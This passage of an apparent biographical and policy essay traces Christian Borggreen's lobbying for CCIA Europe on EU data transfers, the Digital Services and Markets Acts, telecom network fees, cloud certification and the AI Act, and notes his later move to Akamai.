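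Standard contract clauses remained valid, but companies that relied on them now had to check whether the law of the destination country would let the recipient keep its promises. If it would not, data-protection authorities had to stop the transfer. Bruegel pointed out that a contract between two companies cannot bind a government that has not signed it, so the clauses were much less safe for transfers to the United States than many press reports implied. It still expected companies to find ways around the problem, such as keeping more data in Europe or asking users to consent.

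Alexandre Roure, a senior public policy manager, spoke for CCIA on the ruling instead of Borggreen. In CCIA's *EU Top Court Strikes Down Privacy Shield* (2020), he asked for a "sustainable solution, in line with EU law" and time for companies to change their legal basis. Borggreen and other industry representatives had made similar requests in 2015. CCIA said that more than 5,000 companies had joined Privacy Shield, 70% of them small or medium-sized, and accurately reported the new conditions on contract clauses. Roure did not say whether the United States would have to change its surveillance laws.

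That was the main issue for privacy campaigners. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), by noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, attributes both annulments to American surveillance law and the lack of judicial remedies. noyb says the Commission's third attempt largely copied the first two.

### The replacement and its standing in court

The Commission approved that third attempt, the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023. Its main new safeguard is a Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about American surveillance. President Biden set up the court within the Justice Department by executive order.

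Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that U.S. agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the judges found that bulk collection needed judicial review afterwards, which the review court provided. Latombe appealed to the higher Court of Justice on 31 October 2025.

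A second problem arose in June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and noyb counted 259 references to it in the European Commission's decision. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, so noyb asked the European Commission to withdraw the decision. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, asked for a review.

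Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials on both sides said in November that the ruling did not threaten the framework. The Commission's representative said it mainly concerned the commercial rules, not government access to data. That distinction is fair because the court's objections in 2015 and 2020 centred on government access. But noyb also objects that a president could change the order behind the review court at any time, which would directly affect government access.

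The framework remains in force, with more than 3,700 participating organisations in November 2026. Latombe's appeal is still pending. *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026) reports that Schrems announced another challenge in July, but he had not filed it by mid-November.

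## Platform laws, network fees and departure, 2020 to 2023

On 15 December 2020 the Commission proposed two laws on online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for how online services must handle illegal content and treat their users. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts the conduct of very large platforms, called gatekeepers in the Act because other businesses depend on them to reach customers.

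The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to CCIA's summary of the proposal, these platforms would have to undergo yearly audits, appoint a compliance officer and disclose the main parameters of their content recommendation systems. Fines could reach 6% of annual turnover.

The DMA requires or bans particular practices in advance, so the Commission does not have to prove that each one has harmed competition. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from other companies or combine a person's data from different services without consent. It must allow rival app stores on its operating system. If it runs a large messaging service, it must let smaller services connect to it on request. The proposal set the maximum fine at 10% of worldwide turnover.

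### A general welcome and detailed objections

In a brief, friendly statement that CCIA published the same day, Borggreen welcomed the proposals' objectives but did not mention any specific provisions. He said he hoped the negotiations would make the EU "a leader in digital innovation, not just in digital regulation".

Borggreen's specialists gave their views in a separate release. Kayvan Hazemi-Jebelli, CCIA's competition counsel, wanted the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to "target problematic conduct rather than company size". Victoria de Posson, a senior manager, warned that special rules for the largest platforms could push illegal content towards smaller services. She welcomed a provision that let companies search for illegal material voluntarily without being penalised for it.

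This division of labour suits a trade association, because the head of office has to stay on good terms with the officials its specialists contradict. It also makes Borggreen's statement a poor guide to what CCIA wanted. A position paper that CCIA (2021) published in March is much more informative. CCIA supported a single EU law over separate national ones, but asked for changes that would have narrowed the DMA considerably. It reserved judgment on the individual prohibitions and concentrated on which companies the law would cover and how the Commission would apply it. The table compares its main requests with the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022).

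| CCIA's request | Final law |
|---|---|
| Cover only "essential" gateways to customers | Covers "important" gateways |
| Drop market value as a test of a company's impact | Keeps a €75 billion market value as an alternative to €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover |
| Impose duties on matters such as ranking and app stores only after tailoring them to each company | Duties apply six months after designation; a gatekeeper may ask for a dialogue, which the Commission may refuse |
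| Exempt conduct that benefits consumers | Allows exemptions for public health and public security, and a suspension if a duty threatens the viability of the company's EU business |
| Oblige the Commission to reassess a gatekeeper on request when the market changes | The Commission may do so on request, and must review every gatekeeper at least every three years |
| Stop countries from adding their own rules, even under competition law | Stops extra national rules on fair and contestable markets, but not under competition law |
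| Keep private claims out of national courts | Forbids gatekeepers to stop users from raising breaches in national courts |

CCIA got part of what it wanted on reviews and national rules, although the limit on national rules was already in the Commission's proposal. It lost on nearly everything else.

CCIA's most important request was for tailored duties. It argued that the same practice can be harmful on one service but not another, and that a badly fitting duty could, for instance, expose consumers to more fraud. The final law partly addresses this by letting gatekeepers take strictly necessary measures to protect their devices and operating systems. But if every duty had waited for a decision about each company, the DMA would have been almost as slow as the competition cases it was meant to supplement. When negotiators agreed on the law in March 2022, CCIA (2022) still objected that it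 applied remedies from individual cases on a "one-size-fits-all basis".

CCIA wanted the DMA to be broader in one respect. It asked for the law to cover gatekeepers active in only one or two countries, and it cited the Commission's review board, which had found that the proposal did not explain why it left out services such as content streaming. CCIA's members would presumably have preferred their competitors to face the same rules. The final law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper only if it offers the same service in at least three countries, although the Commission can designate companies below the thresholds. The list of covered services still does not include subscription streaming.

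### A better result on the Digital Services Act

CCIA's objections to the DSA grew as Parliament amended it. In June 2021, CCIA criticised strict deadlines for removing content, special rules for online marketplaces and restrictions on targeted advertising. It also joined groups representing startups, advertisers and media companies in asking Parliament to keep the principles of the older e-Commerce Directive (CCIA, *16 leading trade associations call on MEPs to ensure the DSA remains*, 2021). These included the country-of-origin principle, under which an online company answers mainly to the country where it is established. By December, CCIA (2021) was also worried about users' rights to challenge decisions and about giving data to police and researchers.

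The final text met several of these concerns. The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) protects voluntary searches for illegal content and rules out any general duty to monitor what users post. According to a parliamentary press release carried by IEU Monitoring (2022), platforms must remove illegal material "swiftly" after a report, a looser requirement than a fixed number of hours. Parliament won bans on targeting advertisements at minors and on targeting based on sensitive data, but other targeted advertising remained legal.

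The final law kept the special regime for the largest platforms. According to the European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* summary, these platforms must assess each year how their services contribute to risks such as illegal content and election manipulation. Users also gained the right to complain to a platform, take a dispute to an out-of-court body and seek redress.

It is hard to say how much of this was CCIA's doing. The Commission's draft already included the protection for voluntary searches, and people outside the technology industry also had reason to fear that tight deadlines would lead platforms to delete lawful posts. When the negotiators finished in April 2022, de Posson again spoke for the association, praising their work in CCIA's *Digital Services Act* (2022) and saying that important details still needed clarifying. European Sources Online's chronology dates the law's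 full application to 17 February 2024, after Borggreen had left.

### Who pays for internet traffic

Borggreen was much more outspoken about the network fees that large European telecom operators wanted to charge content companies.

A household pays an operator for internet access. A streaming service pays for its servers and for delivering its films to the operator's network, either through a carrier or over a direct connection. It may also keep copies of popular films on servers near viewers, so that each viewing does not require sending the file across an ocean. The operator carries the data over the last stretch to the home and says it gets almost nothing from the streaming service for doing so.

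ETNO, the operators' association, revived its 2012 demand for network fees in 2022 with a new study. Replying for CCIA, Borggreen accused the operators of wanting to "double-dip" and compared them to energy companies charging washing machine makers for electricity that households had already paid for. He also took part in ETNO's debate on the subject on 16 May 2022. The speakers included officials from the Commission and the European telecom regulators' body, according to ETNO (2024).

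The washing-machine comparison is imperfect because households pay for electricity by the unit, as Borggreen himself pointed out, while many pay a flat rate for broadband. Someone who streams all day may therefore pay the operator no more than a neighbour who only reads email. Charging both sides is also not always wrong, since newspapers take money from readers and advertisers. A better reason to be suspicious of network fees is that a streaming service can reach an operator's subscribers only through that operator, which would have a strong position in setting the price.

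In GSMA's *A call for Fair Share legislation*, an open letter published after Borggreen left CCIA, 21 telecom companies argued that the largest technology companies had the stronger bargaining position, so operators could not negotiate adequate prices with them. They wrote that traffic was growing by 20% to 30% a year, while retail prices were generally falling and many operators barely earned their cost of capital. They also said that Europe needed at least €174 billion of new investment by 2030 to meet its connectivity targets, and that content companies had no financial reason to send less data. They wanted the law to oblige only the very largest sources of traffic to negotiate a contribution, with a dispute procedure if the talks failed.

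One of the signatories was BT, itself a member of CCIA.

### The battle of figures

In October 2022 CCIA and DOT Europe, another association of internet companies, presented a study by the consultancy Analysys Mason. According to CCIA's *Network Usage Fees* (2022), technology companies invested €22 billion a year in Europe's internet infrastructure, which saved telecom operators and other internet providers about €950 million a year. Borggreen said the study "refutes telcos' claims" and that Europeans would pay for the fees through more expensive cloud and streaming services.

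Politico reported that a study for the operators Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone put the network costs caused by technology giants at €15 billion a year or more. A joint statement by operators' chief executives, which Vodafone published, gave a range of €15 billion to €36 billion, which is too wide to be a firm basis for charging those companies.

The €22 billion does not settle the dispute either, because it includes data centres and undersea cables that the technology companies need for their own services, and it does not pay for the fibre that connects homes. The €950 million is more relevant because it measures what operators save, but it is only about 6% of the other side's lowest cost estimate.

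Analysys Mason also found that internet providers' network-related costs rose by only 3% between 2018 and 2021, while global traffic rose by more than 160%. This result was more damaging to the operators, because if costs barely rise when traffic more than doubles, it is difficult to blame content companies for most of those costs. Traffic also grew faster than the 30% a year the operators described, which comes to about 120% over three years, though global traffic may have grown faster than traffic in Europe.

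Both studies came from interested parties, so the regulators' view deserves more weight. BEREC, which brings together Europe's telecom regulators, "found no evidence that such mechanism is justified". CCIA quoted this passage often and fairly accurately.

Borggreen also said that network fees had failed in the only country to try them, South Korea. In a 2022 study for Germany's telecom regulator, quoted in slides on the ITU's website, the consultancy WIK-Consult found that Korean users faced higher costs, slower connections and less varied content. In 2021 carrying traffic to the rest of the internet cost 8.3 times as much in Seoul as in Paris. Korea's experience is a serious warning, but its rules required payments between internet providers, while the European operators wanted content companies to pay them directly.

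### The consultation and what followed

The Commission opened a 12-week consultation on 23 February 2023. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said "all options are on the table", though he had already spoken sympathetically of the operators' case. In CCIA's *Network Fees* (2023), Borggreen welcomed the consultation but feared the Commission had already accepted the operators' demands. CCIA complained that only telecom and technology companies could answer most of the questions, which left out consumer groups and others. Borggreen called network fees "a terrible idea" and "old wine in new bottles".

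Borggreen also said that network fees would undermine the open internet by treating data differently. EU net-neutrality law requires operators to treat all traffic equally, whatever its source, and the operators said they would respect it. Charging a fee would not necessarily slow anyone's traffic, so the effect on the open internet would have depended largely on what an operator could do to a company that refused to pay.

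By the time CCIA submitted its full answer in May, Alexandre Roure was speaking for the office. CCIA's *EU Network Fees Lack Justification and Would Harm Europeans, New Paper Warns* repeated Borggreen's central argument that customers should not pay twice.

CCIA's side prevailed on the main question, whether the EU would adopt network usage fees. In July 2025 the White House announced that the EU had confirmed, as part of a trade deal, that it would not. According to a Reuters report in the South African news site TechCentral, a Commission spokesman insisted that the EU remained free to make its own digital laws, but said it had assessed the idea after a 2024 policy paper and believed a fee was "not a viable solution". He also said the decision not to adopt a fee would not apply to American companies alone.

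The dispute continued over the Digital Networks Act, the Commission's planned overhaul of telecom law. In June 2026 the Commission said the act clarifies the procedures for connections between networks and other companies. CCIA claims that it contains "backdoors" to network fees. The operators had asked for an obligation to negotiate, backed by a procedure for settling disagreements. Such a procedure is not itself a fee, but it would differ little from one if an authority could impose a price at the end.

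### Cloud certification and the AI Act

A quieter dispute concerned the EUCS, a proposed EU scheme for certifying the cybersecurity of cloud services. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafted three levels of assurance. The highest would require a provider to have its global headquarters in the EU, be free from effective control by a non-EU company, store and process data in the EU, and employ its customer-support staff there. American providers such as Amazon and Google, both CCIA members, could not have qualified for that level.

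CCIA Europe commissioned a study of these conditions, Bauer's *Building Resilience*, during Borggreen's last months there. Bauer pointed out that the scheme was formally voluntary but that governments could make it compulsory for important sectors such as energy and health. He argued that shutting out foreign providers would deprive customers of some of the best security technology and could provoke American tariffs on up to $12 billion of EU exports. France, whose national scheme inspired the conditions, had certified only seven services since 2016, all from companies headquartered in France. Bauer wanted to limit the EUCS to technical and transparency requirements and leave any decision to exclude foreign companies to a formal legislative procedure.

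Supporters of the conditions worry about who controls the provider as well as how secure its software is. In its proposal for the *Cloud and AI Development Act* of 3 June 2026, the European Commission notes that three non-EU companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market. Foreign laws may oblige them to hand over data, and a decision taken abroad could interrupt their services. Better encryption or faster security updates would not remove the risk of interruption. Bauer used much the same market share to show how costly exclusion would be, and both conclusions follow from it.

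The EUCS had still not been adopted in June 2026, though the Commission said work on it would resume. The Commission now accepts that cybersecurity certification is unsuitable for addressing wider concerns about foreign control. It addresses these in the proposed act instead, which would create several levels of "sovereignty" for cloud services and require governments to decide which uses need which level. CCIA's study had recommended separating the two issues and using the legislative procedure, but CCIA strongly opposes the resulting proposal.

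Borggreen did less public work on artificial intelligence. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban certain practices and set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Borggreen told CCIA's readers that he was "encouraged" by the risk-based approach but wanted the text clarified to avoid "unnecessary red tape". A year later, in CCIA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he asked Parliament to narrow the definition of AI so that the law would not cover whole categories of technology. CCIA (2023) announced in February that it had hired Boniface de Champris, previously at a public affairs agency, to expand its work on AI.

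### Departure and Akamai

CCIA still called Borggreen a Vice President in its statement on AI of 22 April 2022. It called him Senior Vice President in its October release on network fees, so he received the new title between those dates. He remained head of the office.

According to The Org, Borggreen moved to Akamai in July 2023. The site also says he significantly increased CCIA's membership and staff and launched its expansion into the United Kingdom. The Org is a weak source, but the date fits the announcement of his successor that September.

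CCIA named Daniel Friedlaender as Senior Vice President and head of the office on 20 September 2023, without mentioning Borggreen. Friedlaender, a Swiss and Canadian national, had represented the recording industry before opening the broadcaster Sky's Brussels office in 2016. He had also chaired the European VoD Coalition, a group of streaming companies that opposed network fees alongside CCIA.

Borggreen is Head of Public Policy for Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America at Akamai. The Org also lists him as a Senior Director. Akamai delivers other companies' content, so it has its own interest in what network operators charge for traffic. As an American cloud provider, it also has an interest in European rules on foreign ownership.

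His public work there has dealt more with security. In April 2025 he appeared in *Tech-à-Tech Featuring Akamai’s Christian Borggreen* (2025), a video interview by the Business Software Alliance, another trade association. He discussed how Akamai's servers support services from hospitals to airports, why Europe had become a major target for cyberattacks, and which sectors were most at risk.
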